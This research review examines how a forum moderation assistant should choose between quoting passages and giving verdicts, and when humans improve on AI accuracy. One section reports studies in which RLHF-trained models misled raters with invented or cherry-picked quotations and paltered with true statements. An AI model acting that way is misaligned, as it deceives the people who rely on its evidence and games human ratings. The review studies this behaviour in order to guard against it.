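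Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where the reward model gave it the lowest scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

GopherCite's design prevented invented quotations but did little to control which passages it quoted. GopherCite always wrote its answer before choosing a quotation. The reward model received the chosen quotation but not the rest of the document, so it couldn't penalise GopherCite for leaving something out. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

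Newer methods often reward citations statement by statement. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, a judge model gives each statement 1 point if its citations fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. It also checks whether the cited text is relevant. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar pair of scores and combines them as follows:

score = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

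If the assistant cites only one reply to show that the poster followed Dana into two threads, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1, so the score is 0.67. Training on this score teaches the assistant to add the second reply but not the invitation, since no statement needs it as evidence.

To cite well, models seem to need training that rewards citations as well as correct answers. In *MCite-RL* (2026), citation precision rose only slightly when training rewarded only correct answers, and much more when it also rewarded citations. Khan and Bhuyan likewise found that three agents trained to answer correctly were no better than the original model at citing what they had used.

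Current models are good at copying text but less reliable at choosing enough of it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, giving them sections of the relevant medical guidelines. The models had to support every statement with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked the wording, and a judge model assessed whether the quotations supported the statements.

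| Model | Statements with a word-for-word quotation | Statements fully supported | Fully supported after a second search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported only part of the statement. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they usually found the missing support, which the model had left out (last column). A second search is therefore an easy improvement, at least for statements the assistant has already made.

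Scores vary widely between tests. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations passed a fact check, compared with 39–59% for OpenAI's models, which gave more citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Claude models did well when the test examined the citations they gave, and badly when it checked whether every detail had support. The models and tasks also differed between tests, but a forum should test an assistant on the property it needs.

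### Passages chosen to persuade

A model might choose true quotations one-sidedly, to win agreement. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested passages that people had chosen for that purpose. Each question concerned a story of about 5,000 words and had one right and one wrong answer. For each answer, a professional writer picked one to three short quotations and wrote an argument. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong. Readers then had 90 seconds to look at the story.

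On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, readers with only the story were right 68% of the time. Quotations for both answers raised this to 73%, and with the arguments added it was 72%. The pattern was similar on the other questions. So quotations helped even when advocates chose them, as long as both sides had an advocate, but the arguments added nothing.

Each extra quotation for an answer also raised the share of readers choosing it by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.2 when they saw the arguments too. Some of this effect may be legitimate, because answers with more quotations may have had more evidence behind them. But if moderators reacted the same way to four passages for a breach and one against, the three extra passages would raise the share who found a breach by about eight points.

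Arguments didn't help readers even when counter-arguments were added. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), selected readers with up to five minutes were right 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference.

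Later work with trained models gave more encouraging results for hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was a language model. On hard questions, it was right 56.7% of the time after reading a case for one answer, 62.0% after reading separate cases for both, and 65.7% after reading a debate. More than half of the improvement came from adding the second case, and the rest came from letting the two sides respond to each other.

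A model trained on people's ratings may learn to pick evidence that convinces them, whether or not its answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, a model was no better at answering questions about long stories. But the share of its wrong answers that people accepted, given three minutes to check, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations or with real ones cherry-picked from the story.

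These figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the setup never gave the reward model the story, and gave the model being trained an extract too short to answer about 87% of the questions. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the tests with people. They also accept that the general risk is real.

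For an assistant that selects passages, the flaw is as informative as the original result. GopherCite's reward model wasn't given the whole source either. A rater who sees three quotations from the cycling thread, but not the thread itself, will reward a persuasive selection and can't tell what is missing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar problem in a simulated marketplace, where training on human feedback made users more satisfied but also increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

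### Passages for both sides

The obvious remedy is to make the assistant search for both sides in separate runs, one for the best evidence of a breach and the other for the best evidence against, so that a verdict formed in one run doesn't affect what the other returns. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain both sides, it sometimes invented facts to support the wrong one. An assistant can't do this if it can only quote and a program checks the wording, but it can still return irrelevant passages.

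Asking for a fixed number of passages per side can also create false balance, as when news reports give a fringe view the same space as a scientific consensus. Suppose a member writes to Dana, "I know your route home. Watch your back," and then, "You were warned." The first message is 50 times as likely if there is a breach, and the second 20 times. The assistant has to find two passages for the other side as well, so it returns a smiley and an old compliment about Dana's bike, which are 1.1 and 1.2 times as likely if there isn't a breach. If the four are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is about 760 in favor of a breach. Even in the spot checks, where 5% of posts are breaches, that makes the probability of a breach 98%. But the case looks close to the moderator, who sees two passages on each side.

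Models don't seem especially prone to false balance unless the format requires it. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models showed almost none on settled science, even with sceptical users. One of them asserted the consensus more strongly when the user expressed doubt.

Hearing both sides doesn't always make people less accurate about established facts, either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on people with mainstream or sceptical views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single AI adviser. However, debaters can point out that the other side's evidence is weak, while a list of quotations can include a smiley without warning that it is weak evidence. People also started at only about 62% accuracy, so these claims weren't clear cases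 to them.

The assistant should therefore search equally hard for evidence on both sides but show only what it finds. For the threat, it would quote the two messages and add that it had searched all 46 messages in the thread and found no evidence for the other side. The moderator can't verify that from the quotations, so the forum needs to test how often the assistant misses evidence on each side. Showing only one side comes close to giving a verdict, but in this case the evidence is one-sided. An assistant that chooses between verdicts and evidence for each item would probably return a verdict here anyway, and quote both sides for posts like the one about Dana's brakes, where each side has something worth quoting.

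## Do people still add accuracy when the model is more accurate than they are?

Reading passages is worth a moderator's time only if the moderator then decides better than the model would have. That is harder now that, on many questions about whether content qualifies, models are more accurate than the people who check them.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

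People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team in the review found both patterns using the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
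| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who spot fake reviews little better than chance have almost no basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, so it might have been a feature of older systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was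 better (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some details may be wrong. But the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone.

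Combinations of people and generative AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. An assistant that finds passages and leaves the judgement to a moderator divides the work this way, but the result is only a correlation across very different tasks.

These experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first review. Only ten had conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the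 studies could explain the pattern.

### Accuracy at each level of confidence

A forum deciding which posts to give its moderators needs to know how accurate people are when the model is nearly certain and when it is guessing. An average over many tasks doesn't show this. Agarwal and colleagues build their method around the relationship between the model's confidence and people's accuracy.

Suppose a model gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. If nobody reviews the statement, the model answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x). Anyone who used x perfectly would do at least this well, because they could always copy the model. Real people sometimes do worse, and the model should then decide alone:

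automate when V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

This is the rule for choosing between a verdict and passages, with the person's accuracy measured separately at each level of confidence and no allowance for the cost of reading. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V as follows:

| Model's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who see it, V(x) | Accuracy of the model alone |
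| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the model when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range.

A designer can also use V to decide how much to tell people about the statements they do judge. Suppose two kinds of statement are equally common, one with a probability of 0.24 and the other with 0.81. If people see the exact figures, they are right 73% of the time on the first kind and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. If they see the average of 0.525 for both kinds, they are right only about 63% of the time. Exact figures work better here because V is convex, which means that the average of its values at two points is at least as high as its value at their midpoint. When V is convex everywhere, replacing exact figures with their average never improves accuracy.

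V may not be convex if people stop putting in effort as soon as the model reports fairly high confidence. Accuracy can then dip at moderate levels of confidence, and hiding some of the detail about the model's confidence would help. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, a plain yes or no worked better than the full probability for loan specialists, who had no information that the model lacked.

Once a designer has estimated V, they can predict the accuracy of any policy that automates some items and sets how much to disclose about the rest. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Under this assumption, people told "50%" do equally well whether the model is unsure about every statement in the group or certain about each one, with half true and half false. That can't be exactly right, because statements that are obvious to the model are often easier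 for people too.

### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in two stages. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of true and false claims based on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. GPT-4o supplied the probabilities, which the researchers calibrated against the known answers. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants had a link to a Google search, so they could find information the model didn't have. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance to win $20, and learned the right answer after every statement.

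In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the model's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the model. People did better than the model on statements where it was uncertain and worse where it was confident, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

The researchers used these results to design policies and predict their accuracy. They then tested the policies on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy:

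| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides confident items; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |
| Model decides confident items; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
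| People judge everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People judge everything without the model's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that took no human time because the model decided them.

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the model's probability. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the model were also somewhat easy for them.

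Letting the model decide the items it was confident about, and people decide the rest, was better than having people decide everything and 1.6 points better than the model alone. Showing people the model's probability on their items added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is fairly flat in the middle, so knowing that the model's probability is 40% instead of 60% doesn't help people much.

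A more sophisticated way of combining people's judgments with the model's wouldn't have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues built a classifier that used both the model's probability and the person's estimate, and it was right 75.3% of the time. The best policy, which set in advance who judged each statement, had already achieved nearly all the available benefit.

### Too much confidence in their own research

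People who saw a confident prediction would have done better by copying it. They might have distrusted the model or trusted their own research too much. Suppose the model gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. The person then finds a web page that is twice as likely to turn up if the statement is false as if it is true. The odds should fall to 2 to 1, so "true" is still the better answer. If the person treats the page as five times as likely instead, they end up with odds of 4 to 5 and answer "false", even though they gave the model's prediction its full weight.

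To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the estimates of people who worked without the model to measure how informative people's own research was. They then examined how people combined such research with the model's probability. Participants reacted far too strongly to their own evidence but gave the model's probability roughly the weight it deserved. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the model would have added only 0.1.

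This overconfidence also showed in their answers. Of the statements that people in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. These people were told the right answer after each statement, so feedback alone doesn't fix overconfidence, at least not within 30 statements.

Professionals can make the different mistake of relying too little on a more accurate AI. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring describes an earlier experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessments didn't improve their accuracy on average. They judged their own evidence sensibly but gave the AI's assessment too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both assessments came from the same X-ray. Access to the AI made the radiologists more accurate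 when its predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. The researchers concluded that cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

A moderator could easily double-count evidence in this way. Suppose breaches and acceptable posts are equally common in a queue, and an angry tone is four times as likely in a breach as in an acceptable post. An angry post then has an 80% chance of being a breach. If the model reports 80% because of the same angry tone, the moderator has learned nothing new. But a moderator who treats the tone and the model's figure as separate evidence multiplies 4 by 4, gets odds of 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. Quoting the angry words beside the probability might prevent this by showing the moderator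 where the figure came from, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Over-reliance and under-use in the same reader

Other experiments found that people follow wrong verdicts too readily, which seems to contradict the finding that they give the model too little weight. The two lines of research measure different errors, and the same reader can make both. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 posts. A moderator accepts 85 of the 90 right verdicts and 7 of the 10 wrong ones:

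| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 85 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The moderator accepted 70% of the model's wrong verdicts, which looks like serious over-reliance to a researcher who examines only those verdicts. But the moderator judged 88 posts correctly and would have judged 90 correctly by accepting every verdict, so a researcher who compares the moderator with the model would conclude that the moderator relies on it too little.

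The displays differed too. Agarwal and colleagues showed people only a probability, with no written reasons to persuade them, and explained in training that it was calibrated. Their statements also covered the full range of confidence, whereas many studies of over-reliance used items on which the model was often wrong. People who tend to accept the model's verdicts lose accuracy on such items, but overruling the model is usually a mistake when it is 95% sure.

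Both literatures therefore support letting the model decide the items it reliably gets right and leaving the doubtful ones to people. On doubtful items, showing people only a probability made almost no difference in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, while showing them a verdict with reasons misled them in other experiments.

### A stronger model

Because V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen with a better model without running another experiment. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, about 5,000 of the statements and combined its calibrated probabilities with their existing estimate of V:

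| Model | Model alone | People judge everything and see its probability | Best division of work | Share sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no internet | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no internet | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol would still send about one statement in seven to people, but their checks would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over full automation. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so people are only slightly more accurate than the model on them. If each check takes 45 seconds, checking 139 of every 1,000 statements takes about 104 minutes and yields roughly four more correct answers, or 26 minutes for each additional correct answer. With GPT-4o, each one took about 15 minutes.

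Giving people the final say on everything would now be a mistake if accuracy were all that mattered. It slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy but would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 3.4 points. A forum might still accept that loss so that a person is accountable for each decision, or because people catch a few especially harmful errors that average accuracy doesn't reflect.

These estimates assume that people would respond to a 60% from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to a 60% from GPT-4o. Statements that a stronger model can't settle even with a web search are probably harder for people as well, so the real benefit could be smaller. The researchers also checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

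Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, people double-count evidence that they share with the AI. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, full automation eventually becomes the most accurate option, regardless of how much the evidence overlaps. A person who perfectly combined their own evidence with the AI's would never make the decision worse.

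They also point out that Agarwal and colleagues' main assumption usually fails when people and the model draw on the same evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, people's assessments were only weakly correlated with the model's. A moderator and a model reading the same post would probably agree for the same reasons much more often, so a forum would need to estimate V from its own moderators instead of using these estimates.

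### Finding the items on which people are right

Human review may add little accuracy because people know little that the model doesn't, or because the system sends them the wrong items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations. More than 420 people and the small model GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9%.

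The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. Using the people's answers on exactly those items would raise accuracy to about 78%. Choosing between their answers and the model's by confidence achieved only 69.3%, because the model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items on which the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting a correct suggestion. When the model's answer was wrong, people improved by only 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

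### Contested rules, changing content and missing labels

Calculating V requires knowing the correct answer to every item. Agarwal and colleagues used politically neutral statements, and even some of those had ambiguous answers. If the cycling forum used its moderators' majority view as the correct answer on "repeatedly pursue", V would have the same flaw as the simple selection rule. Reasonable disagreement would count as error, and the result could lead the forum to automate a question its moderators haven't settled.

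People may have more to add when applying the standard requires judgement. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studied a scoring task with ten aspects, including novelty and significance. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's assessments alone were off by about 0.70 points on average, compared with less than 0.50 when people assessed every aspect. Asking people about only the two or three most useful aspects was nearly as accurate as asking them about all ten. A forum could let the model check whether a post names another member, and ask a moderator only whether the behaviour amounts to pursuit.

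Content can also change after the forum has measured its model. Suppose members learn that threats get deleted and start writing, "I'll be there to help in every thread you open." If the model confidently classifies such posts as acceptable, a system that sends people only the doubtful items will never show them to a moderator. The forum can check for this by having moderators judge a random sample of the confident verdicts. If the model's error rate rose from 3% to 15%, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors instead of 3. But moderators may not recognise the new trick either. In a 2021 study described in *Confirmation bias*, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

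Without trusted labels, a forum can't calibrate the model, estimate V or tell whether its moderators are more accurate than the assistant. The moderators who create those labels should decide before they see the model's answer. Otherwise, some of the model's mistakes will end up in the labels, and it will seem more accurate than it is. As models improve, more of their apparent errors may turn out to be errors in the labels, as most of GPT-5.6 Sol's were in that small check. Someone will have to check the sources to find out whether the model or the label is wrong.

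## How to train a model to choose between passages and a verdict

A forum that divides posts between its assistant and its moderators can set the threshold by hand. A model could instead learn from experience which form of answer to give. The developer would show people answers in different forms, such as passages or a verdict, record which forms led to correct decisions, and train the model to use those forms more often. Researchers have tested this idea with simpler tools than a language model, mostly with recommendations and short explanations instead of quotations.

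### Choosing among four kinds of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices towards those that earn more reward. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. One of these people, Daniel, wants to become more flexible, so pilates suits him better than rope skipping. On each question, the system could do one of four things:

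- give no help
- show only an explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- show a recommendation with an explanation
- offer the recommendation and explanation behind a button

The model's choice depended on five facts, which together make up the state. Two were about the question: which concept decided the answer (intensity, goal, medical condition or safety), and whether the AI's recommendation was right. The other three were about the participant: whether they enjoy effortful thinking, how they did on three unaided questions at the start, and how they had done so far on questions about that concept. This gives 64 possible states.

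The reward combined two aims:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help, and λ sets how much the later answer counts. The researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help, then worked out which kind produced the most reward in each state. When only immediate accuracy counts (λ = 0), this comes close to averaging people's accuracy for each kind of help and picking the kind with the highest average.

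The policy trained for accuracy tended to recommend and explain when the AI was right, and to give no help when the AI was wrong. In an experiment with 316 people, those who enjoy effortful thinking were 75% accurate with this policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. In a second experiment with 964 people, the policy beat three alternatives: always recommending and explaining, always explaining without recommending, and choosing at random. This time, the people who outperformed the AI were those who don't enjoy effortful thinking, by 77% to 73%. People didn't learn significantly more with the policy trained for learning than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation, in either experiment.

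The accuracy results have a serious weakness, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge: the policy had information about whether the AI was right. On a question with two possible answers, that information also reveals the correct one, so the system could have given it. A forum's assistant has only a confidence figure, so it would gain less. The data were also thin, with 142 people answering 24 questions each, or about 13 decisions on average for each combination of state and help.

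The explanations without recommendations are the most like passages here. In the larger experiment, people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learned more from them than from recommendations with explanations, but also over-relied on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact that supported the wrong exercises.

### Learning about one person at a time

A policy learned from 142 people may not suit a particular moderator. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns while they work. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one option, sees the result of that option only, and uses the circumstances to choose better next time. One version works like this:

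1. A new item arrives.
2. Modiste finds similar items that the person has already judged, and estimates how often they would get such an item wrong with each form of support.
3. It picks the form with the lowest estimated error, with an adjustment that makes it try forms it has little data on.
4. The person decides, and Modiste compares the decision with the correct answer and updates its estimates.

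In one test, 30 people identified animals in pictures with no support, a model's prediction, or a summary of other people's answers. The researchers had corrupted some of the pictures so that each option was best for different animals. People made fewer mistakes with this version of Modiste than with any one option used throughout, or with a policy learned from ten other people.

In the other test, 50 people answered multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with or without answers from an early GPT-3.5 model. Most people did better with the model's answers, so Modiste only matched a policy of always showing them. It still learned to withhold the model's answers to mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics.

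Personalising the choice is worthwhile only if the best form varies between items. In the picture test, it was certain to vary, and each version of the tool had only five or ten users. Modiste needed just 60 to 100 decisions per person, which a moderator might make in a morning. But it needed the correct answer after each one, which forums rarely have.

### A design for language models

Neither system wrote its own passages or read a rule. Carrying the method over to a language model is a proposal, which might look like this on the cycling forum:

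| | Exercise experiment | Proposed forum assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The concept, the participant's record and traits, whether the AI is right | The post and its thread, the rule, the model's confidence, the moderator's record on similar posts, the consequences of a breach |
| Possible actions | No help, explanation, recommendation with explanation, help on request | Passages, a verdict, a verdict with confidence, passages with a verdict |
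| Reward | A correct answer now or later | The accuracy of the moderator's final decision, minus the cost of reading |

The reward for each post would be:

reward = value of the final decision − (cost per second × seconds spent)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed breach, the values could be −9 for the ban, −1 for the missed breach and 0 for a correct decision.

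Unlike the simple selection rule, this reward doesn't require the assumption that readers follow every verdict, because it depends on what they actually do. Suppose the model is right about 90% of a group of posts, but moderators reject a third of its right verdicts and accept all the wrong ones. The moderators' decisions are then 60% accurate, so passages that would make them 75% accurate earn more reward, even though the model is more accurate than the moderators.

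Training could then go as follows:

1. The developer collects posts whose correct answers experienced moderators agree on.
2. The model prepares a verdict, a confidence figure and a set of passages for each post.
3. The software picks an answer form at random, shows it to a moderator, and records the decision and the time taken.
4. The developer uses these records to fit a program that predicts the reward from each form, given the post and the moderator.
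5. The developer trains the model to choose the form with the highest predicted reward.
6. New moderators test the result on new posts, against always returning passages, always returning a verdict, and a plain confidence threshold.

The most important comparison is between the trained model and a plain threshold. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a policy that set in advance who judged each statement achieved nearly all the available benefit, so training a model to choose may add little. The first step also leaves out posts on which moderators disagree about what the rule means. For these, the developer should instruct the model to return passages.

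The model could also learn to narrow a person's options instead of returning passages or a verdict. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit algorithm to decide how far an AI should narrow a person's options before the person chose. In a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 participants, people who had this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. Narrowing wouldn't help with a yes-or-no question, but if a moderator could choose a ban, a warning or no action, an assistant could rule out the ban and let the moderator choose between the other two.

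The reward above also scores each decision separately, although frequent advice may affect later ones. *When not to help* (2025) simulates people who gradually disengage when an AI keeps advising them on familiar problems, and then follow its advice less on hard ones. The best policy in the simulation gave no advice on familiar problems. A forum could account for this by also rewarding the model for moderators' accuracy on later posts they judge unaided, as the exercise experiment did.

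### The closest existing work

The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine systems that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. It concludes that research on whether a system should act is more developed than research on how it should act.

In *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant uses reinforcement learning to choose between doing nothing, telling the user the best action, and reminding the user of an important observation. The last two are the closest parallels to giving a verdict and returning a passage. The reward weighs the benefit of helping against a penalty for intervening. However, the assistant gets the best action from a known solution to the task, so unlike a forum's assistant, it never gives a wrong verdict.

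In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used people's decisions to train a language model, but only for one form of answer, a short list of features to look for with no verdict. Volunteers used these lists to judge whether a person or an AI had written a post. With the original lists, they were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers used 21,263 of these decisions to fit a predictor of how people respond to a given post and list. They then trained the model to write lists that, according to the predictor, would lead to correct decisions, with a small penalty for length. In a new experiment with 693 people, the trained model's lists led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%.

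This is good evidence that training on readers' decisions can work. But the model was right 76.4% of the time when it judged posts in place of a volunteer, so a verdict might have helped people more than the best list of features. A method that can only improve the list cannot test whether a verdict would have helped more.

A developer could also reward the model for returning passages that contain something new to the reader. *ComplLLM* (2026) rewards a language model for extracting information that improves on what the decision-maker already has. On the forum, this reward would favour the poster's earlier replies to Dana over lines from the post itself.

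### Each decision tests only one answer form

When a moderator sees a verdict and decides wrongly, nobody finds out what the same moderator would have decided with passages. Comparing accuracy in old records can therefore be misleading. Suppose the assistant gave verdicts only when it was confident, and moderators were right 95% of the time with verdicts and 78% with passages. The passages went with the harder posts, and might have been the better choice on every one of them.

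Choosing the form at random solves this problem, and the split doesn't have to be equal. For one kind of post, the assistant might show verdicts 80% of the time and passages 20%. To estimate what would happen if every post got passages, the developer counts each decision made with passages five times, because 1 / 0.20 = 5. If 200 of 1,000 posts got passages and moderators were right about 164 of those, the estimate is 164 × 5 / 1,000, or 82%. The developer has to record the probability of each form when the assistant chooses, since it may differ between kinds of post.

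Smaller differences take more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 85% accuracy, a forum needs about 250 decisions made with passages and 250 made with verdicts. For a difference between 80% and 82%, it needs about 6,000 of each. A forum could therefore learn which form suits broad types of post, but would be unlikely to have enough decisions to learn which suits each moderator on each part of the rule.

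Randomising is also risky when the stakes are high, because some people will get the worse form of answer. A forum can avoid harming members by running the experiment on old posts and not acting on the decisions.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, offer the most complete treatment of the problem. They want to know when to show people extra information, such as a model's prediction. For each type of case, they define:

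value of information = error rate without it − error rate with it

The best policy shows the information only where its value is positive, starting with the cases where it is highest and stopping at the limit the designer sets. The researchers estimate this value by giving each case to at least two people, one who sees the information and one who doesn't. Nobody has to judge the same case twice, but the policy is for an average reader rather than a particular one.

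Giacchetta and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that poor estimates can do. Suppose the estimated values are typically off by 0.10 (the root mean square error), and the policy shows the information in a quarter of cases. The policy can cause at most √0.25 × 0.10 = 0.05 more errors per case than never showing the information, or five more per 100 cases.

In two user studies, the learned policy matched or outperformed letting people choose when to see a prediction, depending on the task. Its advantage may have been smaller on one task because people followed a prediction less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. A forum should therefore collect its training data with the interface moderators will use later, since they may react differently to a verdict they clicked to see than to one already on the screen.

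### Simulated readers

Thousands of human decisions are expensive to collect, so a developer may want a second language model to stand in for the human moderator. But training on that model's decisions can produce a system that helps people less. In the experiment on AI-written posts, people were barely better than chance, while a language model doing the same task was right about three-quarters of the time. When Shu and colleagues trained again using the language model's decisions, people reached only 55.1% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when the training used human decisions.

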